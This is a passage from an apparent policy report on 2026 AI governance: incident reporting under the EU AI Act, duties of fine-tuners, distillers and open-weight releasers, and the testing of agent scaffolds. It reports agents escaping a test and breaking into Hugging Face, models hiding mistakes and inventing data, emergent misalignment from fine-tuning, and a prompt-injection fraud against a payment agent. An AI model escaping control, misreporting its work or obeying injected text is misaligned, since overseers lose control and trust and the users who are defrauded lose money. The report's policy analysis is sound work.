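The wiki and RubyGems cases are harder to fit into either text. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. In the RubyGems case, a failed attempt to exploit a flaw might not count, even if the researchers are right that it happened, because the Act's definition depends on the outcome. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received no formal report, but that does not establish a breach of the law, and Euractiv notes the Act is unclear about how serious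 an incident must be.

### The research exemption

A more basic objection to any EU duty is that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason, although he considers it the most consequential AI security incident so far.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly because OpenAI had not planned such a test, though one could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face.

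Recital 115 of the Act gives more support to a duty to report, because it expects a provider to report when "the development or use" of a systemic-risk model causes a serious incident. The word "development" would add little if the exemption covered everything that happens before release. However, a recital can't override an article, and "development" could also refer to further work on a model already on the market.

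The simplest reply to the objection is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no longer experimental. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, argues that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Sol played a smaller part than the research model, but the Act also covers incidents that a model causes indirectly. Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, the research model would also count as released if it came from the same pre-training run as Sol. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, which does not establish whether they came from the same run.

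Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If every agent had run on a new, unreleased model, the argument based on Sol would not apply. If the agents had also taken no personal data and their developer had not signed the Code, there would be very little case for a mandatory report, even if the agents were just as capable and just as far outside their developer's control.

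Because OpenAI notified the AI Office, nobody had to resolve these questions in July. The notification is weak evidence that the law required one, since a company may report as a precaution or to keep on good terms with a regulator that is about to gain the power to fine it.

### Who learned what, and when

The table separates what companies probably had to disclose from what they chose to disclose. It covers only the frontier AI regimes. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may also have imposed duties.

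| Who learned | What they learned | When | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were behind the attack | 21 July | Choice |
| EU AI Office | OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in | By 21 July | Probably a duty, but the exemption is in dispute |
| EU AI Office | A model from Anthropic had reached three organisations | By 31 July, before the public knew | Uncertain for the same reason |
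| EU AI Office | The RubyGems case | By 18 September | No formal report; duty doubtful |
| California | The Hugging Face break-in | 21 July at the latest | No duty, according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois | The Hugging Face break-in | 21 July at the latest | Choice, as their laws were not yet in force |
| The public | A summary, then a technical report | 21 July and 26 August | Choice |

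Hugging Face had the most urgent need to know, but none of these regimes gave it a right to be told. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, while state reports go to state offices. An organisation that failed to detect an agent would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, or on other laws, to find out.

The table omits the British and American testing institutes because neither can require an incident report. The Seoul commitments set no reporting deadline. GovAI also notes that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident, so METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's transcripts only because the company allowed it.

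### OpenAI's new reporting rules

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode in September, it said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. It had treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident, for which there was an established procedure, but the wiki episode as another example of misalignment like those it had already shared. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had already signed a standard, the EU Code, but accepts that the Code does not clearly cover the wiki episode.

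OpenAI had some incident procedures before the summer. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. But the company may never use these procedures if it decides that an event is a research finding.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains which cases the company will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will contain. OpenAI released six reports with it, on behaviour from the previous six months. According to Constantin's *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026), these include cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

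The new rules usefully go further than the law by covering worrying behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. The law would probably not have required a report on a model that invented data in a test. Reports under the new rules also go to the public, while those under the Code and the state laws go to officials.

However, OpenAI calls the framework voluntary and decides which cases qualify. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies across the industry likewise deciding how, when and what to report after agents break out. California could probably enforce OpenAI's promise only if the company made it part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. This is an inference from the statute, which does not cover every policy a developer posts online.

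### The Commission's questions

The AI Office began using its enforcement powers on 24 August, about a month after OpenAI's disclosure. That week, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, would not say which companies had received requests for information. In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

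Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission is ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act. This broad public position does not address the lawyers' argument based on the Article 2(8) exemption. The Commission may not need to address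 it yet, because it can ask about security and monitoring for models already on the market whether or not the exemption covers the tests.

In November, four months after the break-in, the Commission, the regulator with the strongest powers over both companies, asked them for more information. According to Uuk, it still had to ask how many incidents had happened, as well as where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

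### California's lawsuit

In the United States, state lawyers acted before any incident-reporting office did. By early September, 15 states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be kept, and California's Attorney General was reportedly investigating. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

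That claim concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so it does not depend on whether SB 53 required the company to report them. The warnings from May and June will probably matter a lot, because they are evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. If the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, California could obtain internal messages, test records and the reasons staff gave for letting the evaluation continue on 27 June, none of which SB 53 would have required in an incident report.

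## Who is responsible for a model after it has been fine-tuned, distilled or released openly?

In the incidents of 2026, the company that trained each model also ran it. Many models involve several organizations. A developer trains a model, a second company fine-tunes it on legal documents, a third builds the fine-tuned model into a product, and a law firm uses the product. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls these four the foundation model provider, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the deployer. If the model starts helping people commit crimes at one of these stages, each organization has some reason to think another should have caught it.

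Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a developer who modifies a model can increase its risk by making it more capable or weakening its safeguards, and can do either by accident. That developer may know too little about the original model to find the new risk, and the original developer can't foresee every change. For example, a company building a chemistry tutor might make a model better at chemistry in general without thinking to test whether it could help someone make weapons.

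### What the EU Act says about modifiers and users

The EU AI Act has a fairly clear rule for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must tell the new one, where relevant, what it knows about the system's limitations and ways of failing. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models, adds that retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider had not planned for it in its first assessment.

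A user who doesn't modify a model normally has few duties, but using it for a different purpose can bring many more. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates. In their reading, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand.

Article 25 has no rule on modifying general-purpose models. The Act's preamble says that people may fine-tune such models "into new models", but no article specifies when that happens or who then has to comply. Hacker and Holweg consider an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. On a narrow reading of the Act, only original providers have duties, so the organisation would have none, and the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. The rules for high-risk systems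 don't normally cover chatbots either, so nobody would have to test the new model.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission tried to settle the question in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is added training that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model (full text reproduced in PPC Land, 2025).

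For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is therefore 10^25. The guidelines' formula for estimating a large language model's training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on one billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6×10^20 operations, or 0.006 percent of the threshold. The modifier would have to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach it.

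A modifier often doesn't know how much computation the original developer used. If it can't find out or estimate the amount, the line for becoming a provider is a third of the threshold for the model's legal tier, or about 3.3×10^24 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model. In the example, a modifier who knows nothing about the original would become a provider after using a third of the computation that an informed one could use. The one-billion-token job would still use only 0.018 percent of that lower amount. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so the line is uncertain for the few modifiers near it.

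A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version counts as one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models.

The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test in 2025, and said it might change its approach as technology developed. The rule seems to have survived unchanged so far. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the Act's computation thresholds among those priorities. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* summarises the amending law and mentions later deadlines, new prohibitions and new powers for the AI Office, but nothing about modifiers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models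 under AI Act* describes newer answers from the AI Office, in which responsibility depends on the level of modification and on who has operational control, but it reports no new number. In March 2026, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still listed how much change creates a new model as an open question.

### Who answers for changes below the line?

The guidelines do not directly assign responsibility for smaller modifications, but their reasoning suggests that the original provider should allow for them in its own assessment of systemic risk. One justification for the rule is that the provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change that risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code of Practice fits this reading, since it asks signatories for safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking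 into account how they release the model.

Developers probably cannot predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique for doing this and were sceptical that one would appear soon.

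Responsibility also depends on who holds the weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. The customer supplies the data but never receives the weights. Under the guidelines, control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. The developer could therefore count as the modifier, and the customer's version would be another version of the developer's own model, which the developer has to assess throughout the model's life. This argument fails for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the model controls the weights.

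Another gap opens when companies split the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations, just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and another adds 2×10^24, bringing the total to 1.1×10^25. The second company is not a provider under the one-third rule because it added only 22 percent, and the first company's model never crossed the threshold. Hacker and Holweg describe an earlier AI Office proposal that would have covered this case by making a modifier responsible if the combined computation first crossed 10^25. The final section on modifiers has no such test. If the Commission knew about the model, it could still designate it as a systemic risk.

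Hacker and Holweg argue that a company should also count as a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's model, say as "PromptCompany-GPT", even if it trains nothing, because it lends the model its reputation. Their argument relies on an analogy with the rule for high-risk systems, and a court might not accept it. If a court did, a company could have more obligations for renaming a safe model than for fine-tuning one to be dangerous.

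### How little training it takes to change a model's behaviour

There is strong evidence that small modifications can have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite several experiments, including one from 2023 in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and undid much of the model's safety training. Ordinary, harmless data also weakened it, but less. A customer trying only to improve the assistant could therefore have made it less safe without noticing.

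Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that have little to do with the new data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The new model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect went away when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class. The questions were chosen to reveal the problem, so the 20 percent figure does not show how often such a model would give bad answers in everyday use.

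These results make the one-third rule look badly matched to the risk. If each of the 6,000 examples were 500 tokens long, the same training on the 100-billion-parameter model above would take about 2×10^18 operations, less than a five-millionth of the EU threshold. A translation company could cross that threshold by training on trillions of words in minor languages without making the model any more dangerous.

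Some changes to a model need no training computation. Hacker and Holweg mention filters, standing instructions and retrieval, in which a model searches a set of documents before it answers. A model that searches a company's maintenance manuals is probably harmless, but one that searches a nuclear regulator's files might not be. The one-third rule treats them alike because neither involves training.

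### Why regulators count computation anyway

A modifier knows roughly how much computation it plans to use before it starts, so it can compare that figure with the threshold without running any tests. Measuring risk directly is much harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested comparing the capabilities of the original and altered models, or their answers to the same questions, but found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. They concluded that where to draw the line is a matter of policy and law. They also recommended experiments to find out how well simpler measures, such as computation or the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour.

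The number of modifiers also matters. Williams and colleagues describe them as numerous, diverse and spread across the world, from individuals to large corporations. If every fine-tuning job made someone a provider, a dentist who adapted a model to write appointment letters might need a copyright policy. The European Commission says it chose a high threshold so that most people could build on existing models without heavy regulation.

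The Commission made the threshold a fraction rather than a fixed number to treat large and small models more equally. Training on the same data takes more computation in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed number would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

These are good reasons not to treat everyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer like OpenAI, but weaker reasons to require nothing of those below the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the threshold and adding a short structured review of what could go wrong. If the review found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little computation it had used. This would cover the hate-speech model, provided the organisation did the review honestly.

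Testing may be less expensive than it seems. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit of the kinds of fine-tuning it studied takes minutes to hours of computation, and concludes that access matters more than computing power. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is harder, because it takes specialists that a small company doesn't have. The same paper describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for later changes, including retraining. The maker can then make those changes without a new application as long as they pass tests agreed in advance. A model developer could similarly give customers a list of approved kinds of fine-tuning, with a test for each.

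### How the state laws add up computation

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In AGORA's copy of the text, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. A company therefore can't avoid the law by training a model with 9×10^25 operations and passing the threshold later through fine-tuning.

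Adding up the computation works less well when two companies are involved. Suppose the first uses 9×10^25 operations to train a model and the second uses another 2×10^25 to modify it. The total of 1.1×10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, so the modified model arguably counts as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, and neither company reaches the threshold alone. On a plain reading, the model therefore has no frontier developer. A court might avoid this result by crediting the second company with the computation it inherited, but the words "the person has used" make that difficult.

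Nearly all fine-tuning falls outside the law, even when the original model is well above the threshold. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with 10^21 operations does not have to produce a transparency report or report incidents, and the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to it.

Under SB 53, the original developer has duties when it hands over a model. Deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, so the developer must publish its transparency report by then. The definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm to which the developer's deployment materially contributes. These definitions suggest that a large developer that lets others fine-tune its model should consider what they might foreseeably do with it, but no clause requires the developer to test modified versions, and the developer sets its own thresholds.

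The duty to report incidents is even less clear. A developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, but the law does not specify whether another company's version still counts as the developer's model. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but an open licence authorises modification, so this category would rarely apply to an open-weight model.

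### The provisions that disappeared

Earlier bills tried to deal with derivatives more directly. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly (CSIS gives 10^25). Because this threshold was fixed, it equals 30 percent of the original's training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

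SB 1047 also extended the original developer's responsibility to derivatives. CSIS describes duties to control them and to be able to shut down models and derivatives that became too dangerous. None of the later state laws kept these duties, which are hard to reconcile with open release because a developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a second tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. CSIS thinks legislators probably added it because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. CSIS also suggests they removed it because a tier that named distillation would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. Legislators could have met that reasonable objection by broadening the clause, but they deleted it, which left distilled models subject to the ordinary threshold.

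| Text | Another company fine-tunes the model | Another company distils the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Modifier becomes provider above a third of the original computation | Original model's computation does not count |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | New version covered from 3×10^25 added operations | No separate tier |
| Early RAISE bill | No separate tier | New model covered if its computation cost at least $5 million |
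| SB 53 | Modifier covered only if it used more than 10^26 operations itself | No mention |

### Distillation

A distilled model (the student) usually has its own weights, so it is hard to call it a modified version of the model it imitates (the teacher). Under the EU guidelines, a company need not count the computation that went into the teacher when it works out whether the student is a systemic-risk model. If a company used a teacher trained with 3×10^25 operations to train a student with 5×10^24, the student would be well below the threshold, even if it had learned most of what makes the teacher dangerous.

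The company does have to count the computation it used to produce the teacher's outputs, including outputs it discarded, unless the resulting data is public. This adds little to the total, because producing text takes far less computation than training a frontier model. The guidelines are stricter if a company merges the weights of existing models or starts training from existing weights, because it must then count the computation that went into those weights. Two companies could build equally capable models from the same original, one by distilling it and the other by reusing its weights, and get totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

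There is a case for leaving the teacher's computation out of the student's total. A student with one billion parameters can't reproduce all the capabilities of a much larger model, and counting the teacher's full computation would put many harmless small models in the strictest tier. The Commission can also designate a student as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. However, someone first has to find out what the student can do, and the teacher's developer may not know that the student exists.

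SB 53 probably leaves out the teacher model as well, since it counts modifications to a preceding model, and a student model with new weights is not obviously a modification. *Beyond Training* (2026), citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing models among the ways a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold.

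### What developers and institutes have tested

Company frameworks deal mainly with the models the company itself releases. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not require a review of each version that a customer fine-tunes.

The alternative is to test the worst version that anyone is likely to make. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might, and found that even this version did not reach High capability under its framework. This is better evidence than a test of the ordinary model, which would mostly have measured safeguards that anyone could remove. The result still depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker and on the fine-tuning methods available at the time, which will improve while the released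 weights stay the same.

Government institutes can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission because they can download it. In September 2025, the US institute CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI tested the models as DeepSeek released them, so the results don't show what a determined modifier could achieve, but they suggest that the models had little protection to remove.

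*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and others, describes a way to make open models safer before release. The researchers removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that the models never learned the material, rather than training them to refuse questions about it. They reported that this safeguard withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach the models the missing knowledge, far more than earlier safeguards had. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well on a frontier model.

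### Open weights

When a company hosts a model, it can screen the data that customers use for fine-tuning, cut off a customer who misuses the model, and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The European Commission can order a provider to take a model off the market, which would close the official download page, but everyone who already had the weights would keep them.

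The EU Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without charge. None of the exemptions applies to systemic-risk models, so developers of the most capable open models have the same formal duties as developers of closed ones.

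The Act can apply to a model even when it is given away. Wernick and Meding (2025) warned in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that academics who upload models to a public website may be placing them on the market, and that the research exemptions might not protect them. The one-third rule, published a month later, should spare most researchers who only fine-tune someone else's model.

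A developer outside Europe can avoid the EU's duties for model providers by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. It would have to document and assess a model it did not train, possibly without the original developer's help. A small firm could easily be unable to do this for a systemic-risk model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends settling such risks by contract, but someone who downloads a model under a standard open licence has no one to negotiate with.

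Supporters of open release argue that society is better protected when many people can study and use powerful models than when a few companies control them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes this case, and calls the balance between defending society and letting it defend itself "delicate". Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), points out that model makers can't guarantee their products will be used harmlessly, just as makers of web browsers and calculators can't. He argues that if the law held model makers liable for every misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make models. He would instead regulate the use of AI in risky areas such as healthcare and infrastructure.

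Openness also has advantages for assurance. CAISI did not have to wait for DeepSeek to offer access, and academics can repeat one another's tests on the same model. Users can also keep a copy that never changes, whereas customers of a closed model have to trust that the developer tested the version now running.

Howard's argument is most convincing for ordinary uses, where a hospital or a bank stands between the model and the public and can be held to account. It is weaker for a model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, because the person misusing it is already committing a serious crime and won't be deterred by rules on AI in healthcare. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* argues against any general exemption for open models, but accepts that some are not a threat and that developers should be free to release those they can show are safe from harmful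 repurposing. Both sides would allow most open models, but they disagree about who has to prove what before the release of the few that might be dangerous.

*Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es, proposes that those who controlled the relevant choices should answer for the harm: the developer for training and release, the product builder for permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. For open weights, this makes the decision to release especially important, because it is the last one the developer controls. The EU's revised product liability rules treat modifiers similarly. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company which substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer and may have to pay for damage caused by defects. That gives modifiers a reason to be careful even below the one-third line. But a victim has to identify the modifier first, which may be impossible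 if an anonymous account posted the model online, and compensation is of little use after a catastrophe.

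## Who assesses the tools and groups of agents built around a model?

A company can change what a model can do without fine-tuning it, for example by giving it a web browser, a memory and a bank account. The EU's one-third rule for modifiers does not apply in this case, because the company has done no training. Most duties for frontier developers also concern the model rather than the products built with it.

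### What a scaffold adds

Suppose someone asks a model to fix a fault in a large program. Without a scaffold, the model guesses at the corrected code from a description of the fault. With tools, it can open the program's files, run the tests and use the error messages. With memory, it can keep notes on failed fixes and work on longer jobs. With more computation, it can reason more before each step. Other agents can review its work or take on different parts of the program.

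Repeated attempts can matter as much as any of these. Suppose the model finds the right fix 5 percent of the time (an invented figure) and the scaffold can run the tests to recognise a working fix. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts aren't fully independent.

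Small improvements also compound over a long task. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A scaffold that detects a failed step and allows one retry raises each step to 99 percent and the whole job to about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰). A developer who tested the model alone on single steps would record 90 percent in both cases.

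### Measurements that hold the model fixed

Researchers measure these effects by running the same model in different scaffolds, often called harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from several sources, including some of the largest differences. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested models on a small set of real software faults, using both a scaffold made for software work and a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent in the software scaffold and 34 percent in the general one, while GPT-5 solved 46 and 12 percent. In another set of tasks, cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised success from 80 to 100 percent.

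Two studies from autumn 2026 found much smaller scaffold effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent, but one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compared results across many benchmarks, estimated that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds.

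These findings can be reconciled. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three reasonable scaffolds, all of which let the model run commands on a computer, while the Princeton project compared a specialised scaffold with a generic one. A scaffold probably matters most when it supplies something the model would otherwise lack. Success rates also don't show differences in token use. The model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, so a user with a fixed token budget, including an attacker, could solve about twice as many tasks with the second.

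The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. Agreement between the rankings was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (plausible range 0.004 to 0.577). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on retail customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, but that was a difference of only four tasks out of 15, and chance alone could account for about two.

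These studies all measured success at useful work, not how much harm an agent could do with its permissions. Giving a model access to a bank account might not change its score on any of these benchmarks, but it would make its mistakes much more expensive.

### Where the EU divides responsibility

The Code of Practice makes the model's developer responsible for part of this assessment. It expects signatories to consider the software around a model and the computation available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Signatories must also test the model with the expected tools and scaffolds. Under Appendix 3.2 (in the Future of Life Institute copy of the text), this duty covers their own products and also those that other companies already build on similar models, if the signatory knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. The tests must also match the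 skill of the people likely to misuse the model.

A signatory therefore can't ignore agents just because another company will build them, but it has to look only for systemic risks, and only in the kinds of products it knows about. After release, it must monitor the model inside its own products. For other companies' products, the Code suggests methods such as collecting feedback and watching public forums, and the signatory must record how the model fits into a system only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

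Developers had adopted some of these testing methods by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' published practices with Appendix 3.2. The practices included flexible limits on computation in cyber tests and, in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons, reporting results over five attempts. Such tests account for two of the ways a scaffold helps a model, but they cannot cover tools invented later.

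The company that builds the product comes under the AI Act's separate rules for systems, which depend on the system's purpose. The European Commission lists credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A general assistant that can send money, delete files and write to strangers is not high-risk merely because it can do those things. Even for the listed uses, most of the builder's duties start only on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives that date for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

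When one company develops a general-purpose model and another builds a system with it, the AI Office supervises the model, and national authorities generally supervise the system. This division matters less when the same provider develops both, because Article 75 of the Act lets the AI Office supervise the system too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the Office's enforcement role.

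### What the other regimes ask about other people's products

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on what each company develops. None requires the company to assess every product its customers build, although it can refuse to serve a customer whose product it considers dangerous.

The Seoul commitments cover systems as well as models, but they apply only to the companies that signed them, not to a start-up that uses a signatory's model. The state laws apply to frontier developers, not to companies that only build products. They also do not clearly require a developer to publish a new transparency report when its model is given new tools. The British and American institutes could examine a popular agent as any other customer could, but no law or agreement requires them to.

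### A small firm's payment agent

Suppose a bookkeeping firm with twelve employees uses a released model to pay its clients' suppliers. The firm connects the model to the clients' bank accounts and limits each payment to €5,000. It also adds a long-term memory that stores each supplier's bank details, so staff don't have to enter them every month.

A fraudster then sends an invoice with hidden text stating that a supplier has changed banks. The agent saves the new bank details and pays the fraudster. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside material as an instruction.

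Suppose the developer's tests showed that this kind of attack works once in 100 tries. If the firm receives 100 such invoices, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Without memory, a successful attack costs one payment of, say, €4,000, but an agent with memory keeps using the false details. If nobody notices for a year of monthly payments, the loss is €48,000, even though no single payment exceeded the limit. Testing the model without the memory, or the payment tool alone, would miss most of this loss.

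The table shows how the frontier AI regimes divide the work. It leaves out banking, data protection and contract law, which may impose their own duties.

| | Must it test the combination? | What does it know? | Must it report the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Only for systemic risks, and only if it can foresee such products | The model's test results and known weaknesses | Only if the loss counts as a serious incident |
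| Bookkeeping firm | No | Permissions, payment limits, stored memory and logs | No |
| Firm's client | No | Its own bank statements | No |

The developer has probably foreseen payment agents in general, since other companies already sell them. Under the Code, it should therefore test whether a model with such tools could contribute to a large-scale cyberattack or escape human control. But a fraud against one firm's clients is not a systemic risk, and the Code does not require the developer to test this particular memory with this bank connection.

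It is clear from the Act's approach that paying invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the firm has no duty to test under the Act either. If the same agent decided which people could get a loan, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027. No frontier regime appears to cover the combination, which is a fairly safe inference from reading all of them together.

It would be sensible for the firm to test the agent anyway, but it might not know what to look for. The Code's transparency chapter requires signatories to give companies that build on their models the necessary documentation within 14 days. The form covers matters including technical specifications, approved uses and training data, but the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu does not list safety test results among its contents. The firm may never learn about the 1-in-100 figure unless the developer publishes it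 or answers a direct question.

Information about the failure may also fail to reach the model's developer. The Code requires signatories to tell builders and users how to report serious incidents, but it can't require a builder that never signed it to use those channels. If 500 firms each lost €48,000 through the same weakness, €24 million in total, each might see only an isolated fraud, and the developer would have to discover the pattern through its own monitoring.

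### What agent developers disclose

The makers of much larger agent products publish little about how they test them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to record 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Eight of the items concern safety, evaluation and social impact.

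| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Safety items with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with a system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
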